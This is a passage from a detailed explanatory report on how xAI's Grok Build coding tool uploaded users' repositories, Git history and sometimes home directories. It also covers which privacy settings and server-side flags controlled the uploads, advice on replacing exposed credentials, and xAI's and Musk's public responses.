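Most of the uploads probably arrived, because xAI's server accepted every upload that cereblab recorded from the same program. The home directory upload is less certain, because home directories often hold hundreds of gigabytes. At 20 megabits per second, 200 gigabytes would take about 22 hours to upload, and closing the laptop before then would have interrupted the transfer. Even a partial upload could still contain the most sensitive files, because passwords and keys take up little space.

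Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and saw it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything." An article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), probably describes the same case. wetlink's home-directory session could also be that case, so adding the reports together might count one person twice. Neither article explains how the user saw the upload. If the user was looking at a list of queued files, the report has the same limit as wetlink's.

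Several other people supplied smaller pieces of evidence. Two users told The Stack that their logs appeared to show private repositories being uploaded without their knowledge. A commenter called Dhravya used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the Grok Build program, and concluded that it uploaded the whole codebase by default. This finding supports cereblab's description of the program but doesn't show that any particular upload took place. According to The Hacker News, the developer Peter Dedene reported that his account was receiving the same server setting that had switched off cereblab's uploads. His report is better evidence of the shutoff than of what xAI had collected.

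With this many reports, it is hard to believe that something peculiar to cereblab's account triggered the uploads.

### Files that Git ignores

The two bundles that cereblab unpacked show that tracked files and their history went to xAI. The researcher did not test whether Grok Build also uploaded a .env file that a developer had told Git to ignore.

Later coverage was less careful and disagreed about which files the tool uploaded. The Hacker News reported that the bundle left out ignored files that had never been committed. Gergely wrote that the tool "uploaded every last file it could find in your local folder." The Hacker News is right about bundles, but that doesn't rule out other kinds of upload. Gergely's claim may be true of some users, but the analysis that the newsletter quotes to support it makes a narrower claim.

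The queued files in wetlink's log were called before_codebase.tar.gz and after_codebase.tar.gz, which suggests compressed archives, not bundles. A program can put any files in such an archive, whether or not Git tracks them. Suppose the online shop's folder contains cart.py, tax.py and an ignored .env file with the payment provider's key. What leaves the machine depends on how the client packs the folder:

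| Type of package | cart.py and tax.py | Their past versions | The ignored .env file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git bundle | As last committed | Yes | No |
| Archive of the files Git tracks | As they are on the disk | No | No |
| Archive of the whole folder | As they are on the disk | Yes, in Git's own subfolder | Yes |

The name after_codebase.tar.gz fits either kind of archive. A third possibility is that Grok Build skipped whatever .gitignore lists, as programs that copy projects often do to avoid sending gigabytes of downloaded code libraries. Such an archive would include a new file that Git doesn't track yet but would leave out .env.

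The home-directory reports are the best evidence that the client sometimes packed whole folders. Few people track their photos and videos in Git, and Git can't make a bundle of a folder that isn't a repository. If the client sent those files, it probably used a format other than a Git bundle. Even so, this wouldn't show that the client uploaded ignored files from ordinary projects. Most home directories have no .gitignore file covering their contents, so even a client that skipped ignored files would have skipped little there.

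Even finding an ignored .env file among xAI's data wouldn't prove that the client had uploaded the whole folder. *Grok Build Repository Upload*, a guide by the security vendor Gridinsoft, points out that the client could have sent the file in a model request after the agent read it.

The published evidence does not show whether Grok Build uploaded ignored files that the agent never opened in an ordinary repository. Developers with an archive left over in ~/.grok/upload_queue may be able to find out by listing its contents with "tar -tzf". If the list includes .env, the client packed that file.

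### A key committed on Monday and deleted on Tuesday

Suppose the shop starts sending receipts by email. On Monday the developer pastes the email service's key into mail.py and commits the file. On Tuesday they notice the mistake, move the key to an ignored .env file and commit mail.py again. On Wednesday they ask Grok Build to fix a typo on the home page. The agent has no reason to open mail.py, and the key is not in the current version of any tracked file.

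The bundle that the client uploads on Wednesday still contains both commits. Anyone who obtains it can rebuild the project and go through the changes to that file:

```
git clone shop.bundle shop
cd shop
git log -p -- mail.py
```

For Tuesday's commit, Git prints something like this:

```
-EMAIL_KEY = "demo-key-4471"
+EMAIL_KEY = os.environ["EMAIL_KEY"]
```

The minus sign marks the line the developer removed. A stranger wouldn't need to know which file to check, because searching every past change for words like "KEY" or "PASSWORD" usually takes seconds.

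The developer could have prevented this by rewriting the history before Wednesday so that no branch included Monday's commit. Git normally leaves commits that no branch includes out of a bundle. Rewriting the history on Thursday would remove the key from the developer's copy but not from xAI's. If the developer had removed the key on Monday before committing the file, it would never have entered the history, although a snapshot of the folder during a Grok Build session might still have captured it.

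CBINEWS reports that the history in cereblab's upload included keys deleted months earlier. cereblab's GitHub analysis mentions no such keys, so the report's claim probably started as a general warning about what a history can contain.

### Which credentials to replace

The Hacker News advised users to cancel and reissue any credential that the agent had read or that appeared in a tracked file or the Git history. The evidence supports this advice. Replacing credentials in ignored files that the agent never opened is a sensible precaution, because replacing a database password usually takes a few minutes and a stolen one can do enormous damage. Anyone who started Grok Build in a home directory should assume that every key stored there was exposed.

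The developer has to cancel the old key at the service that issued it, because removing it from the code or putting a new one in .env leaves the old one working. The safest order is to create the new key, switch the shop to it, confirm that receipts still go out, and then cancel the old key. Many services also show when and where a key was used, so the developer can look for unfamiliar activity since installing the tool.

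Two of the items that the home-directory user listed need different treatment:

- **SSH keys** let a person log in to other computers without a password. The private half stays on the user's machine, and each server keeps a matching public half. Deleting the private file doesn't lock out anyone who has a copy. The user has to remove the public half from every server and from services such as GitHub.
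- **A password manager database** is normally encrypted with a master password. Changing the master password protects the user's current file, but the old password still opens the uploaded copy. If the old one was short or reused, the user should change the passwords stored inside, starting with email and banking.

All of this is still necessary despite Musk's promise to delete the uploaded data. Axios noted that deletion doesn't eliminate the risk that sensitive information was exposed. Anyone who copied a key before the deletion can use it until the service stops accepting it, and users can't check for themselves that xAI has deleted every copy. Canceling a key makes it useless to anyone who has it, whether or not xAI deleted the data.

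### Code that belongs to employers and clients

The Hacker News noted that, besides source code, a repository may contain customer data and the addresses of a company's internal systems. If a competitor or an attacker obtains any of these, changing passwords and keys won't undo the loss.

The person who ran Grok Build often didn't own the code. A software company's repository may contain years of work by dozens of people, and one employee trying a free tool for an afternoon could have sent all of it to xAI. Git also records a name and an email address with every commit, so the history would have identified colleagues who had never installed the program, including some who had left the company.

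The type of account also mattered, since xAI said it kept no code from business teams with zero data retention. An employee who signed in with a personal subscription might have fallen under the consumer rules even if their employer had negotiated better terms. To find out whether its code was exposed, a company therefore has to ask its developers what they installed and which account they used, not just check its contract with xAI.

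Freelancers have a further problem, because their contracts often forbid them from sharing a client's code with third parties. A freelancer might not have known that the client's repository was being uploaded, which may affect who is to blame. The client still needs to know, because only the client may be able to cancel some of the exposed keys. If the repository contained real customer records, the client may also be legally required to report the exposure.

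Gergely argued that storing secrets this way was reason enough for any sensible company to ban the tool. According to the newsletter, software businesses let only vendors they trust see their code. The developers hadn't knowingly given xAI access to the whole repository, so their employers had no chance to decide whether to trust xAI with it.

### How many users, and for how long

Axios and The Hacker News both reported that the number of affected users was unknown. The public accounts come from a handful of people, some of whom may be counted more than once, and people who inspect their logs are hardly representative of all users. Gergely quoted Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business who studied the uploads, as telling Musk that xAI's storage "must have petabytes of code repos from us," but this was a guess. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. If each user had sent 339 snapshots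 of a 50-megabyte project, it would take about 59,000 users to reach one petabyte, and more if the server skipped files it already had.

A more precise count appeared in November, but for a different product also called Grok Build. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a leak from an app builder inside the Grok chat service. xAI had opened the builder to every plan on August 19 (*Grok Build on web and mobile*, 2026). Claroc, a security company, found 37,571 published apps and could open 35,578 of them without signing in. About one in ten of the open apps contained internal business or personal data. Users had chosen to publish their apps, but in the account Claroc tested, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Outsiders could find the links because opening an app makes the visitor's computer look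 up its address, and some services keep searchable records of such lookups. The leak therefore resulted from a risky sharing default and discoverable addresses, not from the terminal tool's repository uploads.

The uploads lasted about two months at most, because xAI released the terminal tool on May 14 and the uploads had stopped by the end of July 13. Developers who first installed it when Grok 4.5 came out on July 8 were exposed for five days at most. It isn't clear whether the early versions uploaded whole repositories. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said that retention was on by default "in the early beta," but this could refer to session data alone. One commenter under cereblab's analysis described leaked keys and passwords and said they had been documenting problems since about May 18, but posted no logs connecting these to Grok Build.

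Axios listed whether anyone had accessed the uploaded data among the unanswered questions. The client's temporary upload addresses let it add files to the bucket, which doesn't normally include permission to read anyone else's files. cereblab didn't report trying to read from the bucket. Google Cloud can record each time someone reads a stored file, but the customer generally has to turn that logging on. If xAI had done so, its records could show whether anyone opened the repositories before the company deleted them.

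## What each privacy setting controlled

In July 2026, different Grok Build settings controlled whether the online shop's code left the developer's machine, whether xAI kept it afterwards, and whether xAI used it to train a model. If the code never left the machine, xAI could not keep it or train on it. The settings' names gave users little indication of what each one controlled.

| Control | What it governed | Who could use it | How outsiders tested it |
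|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" on grok.com | Training and product improvement | Anyone with a consumer account | cereblab turned it off and still captured a whole repository |
| The /privacy command | Whether xAI kept coding data, and probably whether it trained on them | Individual users | cereblab watched the traffic and found that the command didn't block sending |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Whether xAI kept prompts, answers and code | Teams whose administrator had turned it on | cereblab and wetlink reported no test |
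| disable_codebase_upload in a local file | Whether the client sent whole repositories | Anyone who knew the setting's name | wetlink tried to force an upload, and the client skipped it |
| The telemetry and trace_upload settings | Whether the client sent session archives | Anyone who knew the settings' names | wetlink checked the client's log |

### "Improve the model"

This switch is in the data settings on grok.com, not in Grok Build. Turning it off affects only later data, according to cereblab. cereblab had turned it off before the test on cereblab_api, so the 152,102-byte bundle with the unread file came from an account that had opted out.

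The client gets some of its instructions from xAI's server, through a request to /v1/settings. With the switch off, the server's reply still included these lines:

```
"trace_upload_enabled": true
"upload_enabled": true
```

A trace is a record of a session. The reply shows that opting out had not changed the server's upload instructions to the client.

cereblab wrote that the repository went out "the same way" with the switch on or off, which is slightly more than the tests can show. The run with default settings used an artificial 12-gigabyte repository and a free account, while the run with the switch off used a small real project and a paid one. They can't show whether opting out changed how often the client uploaded, for example. But a single upload with the switch off is enough to prove that it didn't block them.

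Opting out of training did not stop Grok Build from uploading a user's code. The Hacker News wrote that this setting, the one most developers would use, "did nothing here," but it may have kept opted-out users' data out of xAI's training, as it was meant to. Nobody outside xAI can check whether it did.

The switch may not have covered Grok Build at all. The consumer terms referred readers to a separate FAQ for details of the training choice. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) is written for people who use Grok's mobile app or website, and is dated a year before the coding agent came out. SpaceXSI's current security FAQ mentions the switch in connection with the app builder on grok.com and describes different settings for the terminal program. Turning the switch off in July may therefore have had no effect on a developer's coding sessions.

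### The /privacy command

On July 13, xAI recommended on X that consumers without ZDR use the /privacy command in Grok Build to turn off retention and delete data they had already synced, The Hacker News reported. cereblab then tested the command while recording the traffic and described it the next day as "a data-retention setting, not a block on what's sent." After opting out, the shop's developer would still send cart.py to xAI and would have to trust the company to discard it.

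Dhravya, the commenter who had searched the program with Claude Code, found that /privacy changes a value called codingDataRetentionOptOut. The server's upload instruction, trace_upload_enabled, is a separate value. Dhravya listed codingDataRetentionOptOut as governing training and product improvement, although its name refers to retention. It probably governed both retention and training, because xAI later put the choice under the heading "Coding data, retention, and training."

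cereblab's result leaves a gap, however. The repository uploads had stopped by the end of July 13, and the short update of July 14 doesn't give the date of the /privacy test. If cereblab ran it after the uploads stopped, the client would have sent no repository whatever the user had chosen. The test would still show that opting out doesn't hold back the files in model requests, but not what would have happened to repositories a week earlier. xAI could have programmed its server to return trace_upload_enabled: false to every account that had opted out. Dhravya raised this possibility and couldn't settle it.

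It is also unclear when users got the command and could first have used it to refuse the uploads. cereblab wrote that xAI added it after the analysis came out. But wetlink, whose copy of the program was identical to cereblab's, was already recommending it on July 13, and Dhravya found it in the program the same day. The code may have been there earlier without being visible to users, or wetlink may have looked at a newer version by then.

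xAI changed /privacy on July 28. Until then users could add "opt-in" or "opt-out" after the command. Now it opens a row in the settings menu where they pick one, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), which summarizes changes to the published source code. On team accounts and accounts with ZDR, the row is locked for everyone except administrators.

According to the same summary, /privacy does not change the telemetry settings or trace_upload. So xAI's code and documentation match cereblab's description of the command, at least in the later version.

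According to SpaceXSI, Grok Build now also shows a screen asking users to let the company retain data "to improve the product and model," and promises a setting for changing the answer later. This is better than a default that users had to discover for themselves, but it seems to combine two of the three questions, retention and training. A developer who wouldn't mind xAI storing sessions for a while, but doesn't want it to train on them, apparently has to refuse both.

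### Zero data retention

Under ZDR, a team's code still goes to xAI's servers. The June 16 version of *Enterprise Deployments*, xAI's guide for companies, predates the disclosure by almost a month. In it, xAI describes a separate "service identity that skips logging" for these teams' requests and promises to keep no prompts, code or responses "at the inference layer" once a session ends.

The inference layer runs the model, but the repositories went through the storage channel, so that sentence alone wouldn't have covered them. A broader sentence follows, saying that "zero data retention occurs when using Grok Build" if a team has turned ZDR on. On July 13, xAI removed the ambiguity by telling ZDR customers that "no trace and code data is ever retained," Axios reported.

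That statement is about data retention, so it leaves open whether the client on a ZDR team's machine sent repository bundles that the server then deleted, or never made them. cereblab tested only consumer accounts. Repeating the planted-file test on a ZDR account in early July would have answered the question, but a test after the shutoff would find no uploads from any account.

According to The Hacker News, ZDR covered business teams and API use, which left /privacy as the control for everyone else, including individual subscribers. A freelancer might have been able to get ZDR by registering as a team of one, since Grok Build also accepts an API key in place of a browser login and ZDR applies to every key that belongs to a team.

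xAI's current instructions make that look possible but inconvenient. According to SpaceXSI, a team administrator can enable ZDR from a web console "where available," after deleting the team's stored files and accepting the enterprise terms. The company advises most customers against it because features that depend on stored data stop working, including conversations that the server remembers. It isn't clear whether customers could turn it on themselves in July.

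Companies worried about employees logging in with personal accounts could use force_login_team_uuid, a setting in the June guide that makes the client reject any login that doesn't belong to the company's team. If an employer had set it on every work computer, the consumer defaults would not have applied to its developers there.

### Settings on the user's own machine

The first question, whether the code leaves the machine, depended on settings that most users had never heard of. A commenter called tomholford posted a list of them under cereblab's analysis, and wetlink then tested which ones worked. They go in a text file, ~/.grok/config.toml:

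```
[harness]
disable_codebase_upload = true

[features]
telemetry = false

[telemetry]
trace_upload = false
```

The first setting stops the client from uploading whole repositories. The other two stop the session archives. None of them affects the requests to the model.

wetlink had to get around a difficulty in testing the first setting. By July 13 the server was already telling the client not to upload, so a session without uploads would have proved nothing. wetlink therefore forced uploads on by another route, while leaving disable_codebase_upload in the file. The client's log recorded "repo_state.upload.skip" and no queued archives. The skip entry is useful because it shows that the client got as far as the upload step and stopped there.

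This is weaker evidence than cereblab's captures because it comes from the program's own log, not from network traffic. But the same log had recorded wetlink's 339 queued archives, so it would probably have recorded another.

wetlink also published a script that repeats the checks, and advised running it after every update. Grok Build updates itself by default, and a new version could give an old setting a different effect. The script reports a failure if it can't find evidence that a setting worked, so a missing log entry doesn't pass for good news.

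Other settings limit which files the agent opens, and therefore what goes into the model requests and the session archive. They matter because Grok Build reads and searches files without asking in every permission mode, according to the June version of *Enterprise Deployments*. *Reference*, xAI's public list of settings, includes an option that makes the agent's search and reading tools skip files that Git ignores, but it is off by default. Users can also create a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, and deny access to every .env file. Neither option would have kept a tracked .env file out of a bundle.

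### Which setting wins

The client could find conflicting instructions about session archives in the local file, the server's reply and an environment variable. An environment variable is a named value that the terminal passes to each program it starts. For example, a line in a startup script can set GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD to "false" for every session.

wetlink's first comment got the relationship wrong. It warned that the program silently ignored the telemetry and trace_upload lines in the local file, and that writing them "just creates false confidence." Later the same day wetlink withdrew this. Telemetry variables had still been set in the test environment, and they had overridden the file. After wetlink removed them, the log showed trace_upload_source=config, meaning that the client had taken its instruction from the file, and the uploads were off.

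The corrected order is environment variables first, then the local file, then the server. It has these consequences for the session archive:

| Environment variable | Local file | Server | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | On | Uploads the archive |
| Not set | Off | On | Doesn't upload |
| Off | On | On | Doesn't upload |
| On | Off | Off | Uploads the archive |

The first row was the default for consumers in early July. The last row shows that uploads can stay on even when a user has turned them off in the file and the server setting is also off, because a forgotten line in a script sets the environment variable that turns them on. Environment variables meant to keep uploads off can also fail to apply. wetlink set them in a wrapper, a small script that starts the program, so they don't protect a user who launches the program directly.

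disable_codebase_upload works differently. In wetlink's test it blocked the repository upload even though an environment variable had turned uploads on. A user in the last row who also had this setting would send the session archive but not the repository.

The June guide also describes a file called requirements.toml, which company administrators can install on employees' computers to override all of these settings. Neither environment variables nor the server can override the file, and the guide suggests disabling telemetry as one use. An employer could therefore have stopped the session archives before anyone disclosed them, but it would have needed to know that "telemetry" included the text of source files, which the guide doesn't mention.

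Individual users had even less information. wetlink found the two telemetry settings in a configuration guide that comes with the program. An October copy of xAI's public settings list documents dozens of options, including the scrolling speed and whether the cursor blinks, but not disable_codebase_upload or the telemetry settings. In August, the company did add the full order of precedence to its configuration guide, according to Tech Dev Notes.

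### What the terms and the setup guides told users

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the consumer terms in force in July, took effect on April 10 and listed "code, files, folders, drives" among the things a user might provide. They gave xAI a permanent and irrevocable right to use this material "for any purpose," including product development. The terms next changed in October, according to *xAI Terms of Service*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

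The privacy policy also allowed xAI to use personal data "to develop and improve our Service and to conduct research." ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026) preserves this wording from July 12, the weekend of the disclosure. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* justified training on European users' content by citing the company's "legitimate interests," a basis under European law for using personal data without first asking for consent.

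A developer who read all this would have learned that xAI might keep and study whatever they gave it, but not that a session could send the company an entire project and its history. cereblab found no mention of the upload in the install script or the quickstart guide. *Enterprise Deployments*, the more detailed guide for companies, was misleading. It breaks a session into six phases, from the user's prompt to the end of the session, and none of them is a repository upload. It lists storage.googleapis.com, the address that received some of the data in cereblab's 3-gigabyte test, only as a backup source for downloading the program.

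Administrators could block that address without losing core functions, according to the guide. Doing so would have stopped uploads that went straight to Google, but not those that went through xAI's own server. The October version, xAI's *Enterprise Deployments*, describes the six phases and the storage address the same way.

The terms apply to material that users "provide," and it is debatable whether that includes the uploaded repositories. xAI could argue that users provide a folder by starting a coding agent in it, especially since the terms explicitly mention folders. But it is hard to see how someone who typed "Do not read or open any files" had provided the files. The narrower reading seems more natural, though only a court could settle the question.

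The terms made users promise that they had all the rights needed to share their input. Under the broad reading, a developer whose employer owned the code would have broken that promise through an upload they didn't know about. If the user suffered a loss, the terms limited xAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater.

The terms let logged-in users choose whether their data was used for product improvement and training, but not whether it was collected. This fits what cereblab found when "Improve the model" was off. Users could also ask for deletion, which might take up to 30 days. The privacy policy made exceptions for data that xAI needed for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes," in a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*.

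xAI has since replaced the terms. The version of October 27, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), leaves the training choice almost unchanged. It adds that an account registered with a work email address may be linked to the employer's subscription, in which case the employer's administrator can monitor and control it.

### Did xAI respect users' choices?

In a July 15 statement that Willison quotes, xAI said, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Musk had made a broader claim, that "your privacy settings are always respected," according to The Stack. Whether either claim is true depends on which setting it refers to.

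CyberInsider reports that xAI's statement referred to users who had disabled uploads through the command-line program, which points to /privacy or the local settings. xAI is less likely to have meant ZDR, which it discussed separately. "Improve the model" doesn't seem to fit either, because that switch isn't part of the program and never offered to disable uploads. If xAI did mean that switch, the statement would be misleading at best, since cereblab turned it off and the repository was still uploaded.

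The wording of xAI's claim best fits the local settings, which do disable uploads, but xAI more likely meant /privacy, the control it had been recommending to consumers two days earlier. If it meant the local settings, wetlink's tests support the claim, and neither wetlink nor cereblab reported a case in which the client ignored those settings. If it meant /privacy, the claim is much harder to check. Opting out might have stopped the repository uploads through the server, or xAI might have received the repositories and discarded them. Users could not have told whether xAI discarded the repositories or kept them.

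Peter Dedene's report doesn't help here, because it concerned the shutoff from the server and not a choice he had made himself.

The narrow claim may well be true, but it covers few people. xAI acknowledged in the same statement that it retained data by default for users without ZDR during the early beta. To opt out, a developer had to know about the uploads and find a control that the setup guides didn't connect with them. Musk's version is harder to defend. It may accurately describe what each setting did technically, but a developer who had turned off "Improve the model" to keep a client's code private would reasonably have thought that xAI had agreed to leave the code alone.

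## How the uploads were switched off from the server

Most users never changed any of these settings, but their repository uploads seem to have stopped. xAI had changed the instructions its server sent to the program on users' machines, without changing the program itself.

### One program, two behaviors

Programs that depend on an online service often contain features that the company can turn on or off remotely, using a setting called a server-side flag. This lets the company try a new feature on a few users first, or turn off a faulty one without waiting for people to install an update.

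When Grok Build starts, the client sends a request to /v1/settings, and the server replies with a list of names and values. The client checks those values later, when it reaches the step they control. For the repository upload, the check probably works roughly like this:

```
if trace_upload_enabled is true
   and disable_codebase_upload is not true:
       pack the repository and upload it
otherwise:
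       skip the upload
```

If the shop's developer had used Grok Build on Friday, July 10, and again on Tuesday, July 14, without updating it, the client would have uploaded the shop's repository only on Friday. The program had the same SHA-256 hash on both days, and the developer would have seen no difference on the screen.

xAI used remote settings for minor features too. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.98* (2026) lists the removal of one that affected how the agent handled messages typed while it waited for a background task. The same notes mention that a diagnostic command can show some settings as unresolved "before remote settings load," so the client evidently starts first and gets the server's values a moment later.

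### Six retests

On July 13 cereblab ran version 0.2.93 again, six times, and the client made no storage requests. The server's settings now included these values, according to The Hacker News:

```
"disable_codebase_upload": true
"trace_upload_enabled": false
```

The first value has the same name as the local setting that wetlink tested. The second had been true before the change. If xAI's server had begun refusing uploads, cereblab's proxy would have recorded failed requests. It recorded none, so the client never tried to upload anything. An update can't explain this, because the same program had uploaded whole repositories days earlier.

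The retests can't show which of the two flags stopped the uploads, because both had changed. cereblab credited disable_codebase_upload. But when set locally, that flag blocks only whole-repository uploads, and the session archives had stopped too, so trace_upload_enabled probably contributed. Neither flag affects the model channel.

Peter Dedene's account received the same flag, and wetlink's log showed that the server had turned off trace uploads there too. A server can send different settings to different accounts, so a few matching reports don't prove that every user was covered. The Hacker News noted that xAI had not confirmed whether the change reached everyone or was permanent.

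### Sunday evening in California

xAI probably changed the flags on July 12, a day before the retests. A Chinese blogger's account of the uploads, 虎嗅网's *我只让Grok回复一个单词，它就把我整个代码库都偷走了* (2026), already describes the remote shutoff. The page is dated 10 a.m. on July 13 in China, which was 7 p.m. on Sunday, July 12, in California. If that time is right, xAI reacted within about a day of the disclosure, and possibly within hours.

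In the statement that Willison quotes, xAI gave a date consistent with this, saying it had disabled default retention for all Grok Build users "starting on July 12th." xAI didn't mention the upload flags in that sentence, which is about keeping data, but it may well have made both changes together.

### Turning the flag back on

xAI did not immediately remove the upload code from newer versions. Cereblab's retest could not show this because it used a version older than the disclosure. The Hacker News cited a separate analysis that found the code still in version 0.2.99, disabled by the server's flag. Gergely reported that the code remained in later updates, and that Wes Eklund, the Amazon engineer, had also traced the sudden stop in uploads to a feature flag.

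cereblab's retests showed only that the uploads and the flags had changed at about the same time. A stronger test would change only the flag and see whether the uploads came back. The Chinese blogger came close to doing this. The blogger had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make up a test repository, turned Grok Build's upload switch on by hand, and asked Grok to reply with a single word. According to 虎嗅网, the client uploaded the entire test repository and the session data, so the switch does seem to have been what was holding the uploads back.

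The upload also included a Claude Code configuration file from outside the project folder, which contained one of the blogger's real API keys in readable form. According to the blogger, this happened because the client packs any file it has read during a session. Grok Build has compatibility settings for Claude Code, so it may have read the file for compatibility without the model requesting it. Anyone who kept keys in another agent's configuration files should replace those keys too.

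If xAI's server accepted that upload, xAI had told clients to stop sending repositories, but its storage channel could still receive them. That would affect anyone whose computer overrode the server's instruction, for example through a forgotten environment variable that turned session uploads on. xAI could have fixed this by having the server reject the requests, although part of the data might already have left the user's machine by then.

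### No advisory and no release note

The Hacker News found no security advisory or changelog entry about the uploads, and reported that xAI had addressed the matter only on X. Software companies often issue advisories to name the affected versions, describe what happened and tell users what to do.

xAI released versions 0.2.98 to 0.2.101 on July 12 and 13, apparently without mentioning the switch-off. The changelog entries in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) cover topics such as scrolling, display refresh rates and resuming sessions from rival agents. Penligent checked xAI's public status page on July 13 and found no active incident.

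One change in those versions concerned access to files. Users could already write "ask" rules that required their approval for certain actions, but Grok Build sometimes did not ask before reading or searching. From version 0.2.101, the rules applied to those actions too, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.101* (2026). This gave developers more control over what entered the model channel but did not affect the repository uploads.

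xAI's statement on X, as reproduced by CBINEWS, covers zero data retention and the /privacy command but doesn't mention the server-side flag that had stopped the uploads. A developer who ran /privacy as advised and then saw no more uploads would naturally have concluded that the command had stopped them. cereblab publicly identified the flag only some hours later.

An advisory would have been useful even though the uploads had already stopped, because users still had keys to replace and many people who install a coding agent don't follow its maker on X. A company's security staff would also check the release notes when deciding whether employees may keep using a program.

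### A fast fix that xAI could reverse

Changing the flag was the right first step because it took effect without anyone having to install anything, and would have protected even users who had turned off automatic updates. Speed mattered because each new session could have uploaded another copy of a user's repository.

But xAI could turn the uploads back on just as quickly. The Hacker News pointed out that this would not require an update either. xAI would only have to change the server's reply, and users would get no notice unless the company chose to give one. In principle, it could even turn the uploads back on for selected accounts.

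That creates a problem for anyone who has to approve software, because a version number alone is, as Penligent put it, "an incomplete security signal." A company can test version 0.2.93, record its hash and let developers install only that exact file. The same file would have uploaded the company's code on July 10 but not on July 14.

The alternatives differ mainly in who can restart the uploads, and how:

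| Remedy | Helps people who haven't updated | What it would take to resume uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Change the server-side flag | Yes | xAI changes the server's reply |
| Remove the upload code | No | xAI releases a version with the code put back |
| Ask each user for consent | No | The user agrees |
| Make "off" the program's default | No | The user turns uploads on, or xAI releases a version with a different default |

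Removing the upload code gives the strongest protection to people who have updated, because the server can't start a function that isn't there. Grok Build updates itself by default, so most users would have received a version without the code automatically. xAI could restore the code in another update, but outsiders could save the new file and compare it with the old one. They would notice a changed server flag only if they were recording the traffic or checking the client's logs.

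xAI could keep the feature for people who want it by leaving it off by default and asking for consent. Neither measure would protect users if the client let the server's flag override their choice.

xAI could also have used several of these remedies in turn: change the flag at once, remove the code in the next release, and bring the feature back later for users who agreed to it. What it published on July 15 suggests a partial move in that direction, since Willison found that the source still contained upload code but that one upload function had been reduced to returning an error.

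### Why cereblab wanted "off" as the default

cereblab was not satisfied with the shutoff, in remarks that CBINEWS translated into Chinese. The researcher argued that xAI was pointing users to the wrong control. The flag had stopped the uploads for everyone, whether or not they had opted out, while /privacy governed only retention. Developers should not have to opt out again and again to keep their code off another company's servers, so the correct default was off.

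A choice made with /privacy may last beyond one session, although cereblab described it as applying to only one. xAI told users they could run the command at any time to view or change their settings, which sounds like a lasting choice, and nothing in the name of the value it sets, codingDataRetentionOptOut, suggests that the choice expires.

Either way, the argument for having uploads off by default holds, because developers who didn't know about them would not have had their code uploaded.

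Such a default would give xAI far fewer sessions to study when something went wrong, because few people change default settings. The company therefore has a reason to ask users for help, perhaps after a crash, when they can see why the data would be useful, but this only weakly justifies collecting entire repositories without asking.

The July change made "off" the default, but only through a setting on xAI's server. A developer who wanted uploads to stay off regardless of that setting still had to specify this in a file on their own machine. wetlink's verification script reports a failure if session uploads are off only because of the server setting.

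### Since July

No published test has found that Grok Build resumed uploading whole repositories, but few people seem to have checked. The Stochastic Parrot published nine new test runs in October, all of competing agents.

The client still uploaded session data in some circumstances. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (September 4, 2026) describes "trace uploads" at the end of a turn. When a script runs the agent unattended, the program now allows about 150 seconds or more on exit for unfinished uploads to complete. In an ordinary session, users can make Grok Build wait for the uploads before it shows a reply, but that option is off by default.

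These notes don't specify what a trace contains or which accounts send one. In July, the session archives included the text of files the agent had read, so a trace could be sensitive even without a repository attached. The notes are not evidence that xAI was collecting whole repositories again.

xAI's later release notes don't settle the matter. Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects them for versions 1.0.62 to 1.0.77, from October 16 to November 5, and none mentions removing or resuming repository uploads. The closest entry concerns two environment variables, DISABLE_TELEMETRY and DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING. Setting either to any value, even "false," now turns off telemetry and crash reports.

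xAI could restart uploads through a flag without releasing an update, so the change might not appear in release notes. Wetlink's advice to run the verification script after every update is sensible, but a developer who wants to know whether the uploads are still off also has to check between updates, either in the client's log or by repeating cereblab's test with a planted file.

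## xAI's explanation and Musk's promise to delete the data

The server-side flag stopped new uploads but did nothing about the repositories xAI already had. The company and Musk addressed those in a series of posts on X. Basenor's *Grok Build API Zero Data Retention*, from the blog of a Tesla accessories shop, lists the times of the posts:

| Time in California | Who posted | Main point |
|---|---|---|
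| July 13, 8:37 a.m. | xAI | xAI keeps no code from teams with ZDR, and everyone else can use /privacy |
| July 13, 11:38 a.m. | Musk | Keeping some data helps with debugging |
| July 13, 11:45 a.m. | Musk | xAI will delete all user data uploaded so far |
| July 15, 1:44 p.m. | xAI | Default retention ended on July 12, and xAI is deleting what it kept |

### Three hours on July 13

In its first post, xAI treated the matter as a settings issue and directed users without ZDR to the /privacy command. CBINEWS's Chinese version of the post doesn't mention repositories. Users also had to request the deletion of their data themselves. To do so, a developer who had tried Grok Build in May and since uninstalled it would have had to hear about the post, reinstall the program and run the command.

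xAI's post said that all use of Grok Build through an API key also respected ZDR. This could mean that xAI kept nothing from anyone who used a key, or only that a team's ZDR setting extended to its keys. Basenor read it the second way, which fits xAI's current policy of storing ordinary API requests for 30 days. xAI may therefore have kept code from developers who used a key without ZDR in July.

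Two members of xAI's technical staff, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, repeated the company's assurances to angry developers. Musk then wrote that it was "helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data" and that he would appreciate users allowing it. Seven minutes later, he promised that "as a precautionary measure," xAI would ensure all user data uploaded "before now" was "completely and utterly deleted," according to Axios. He added that "zero anything whatsoever" would remain.

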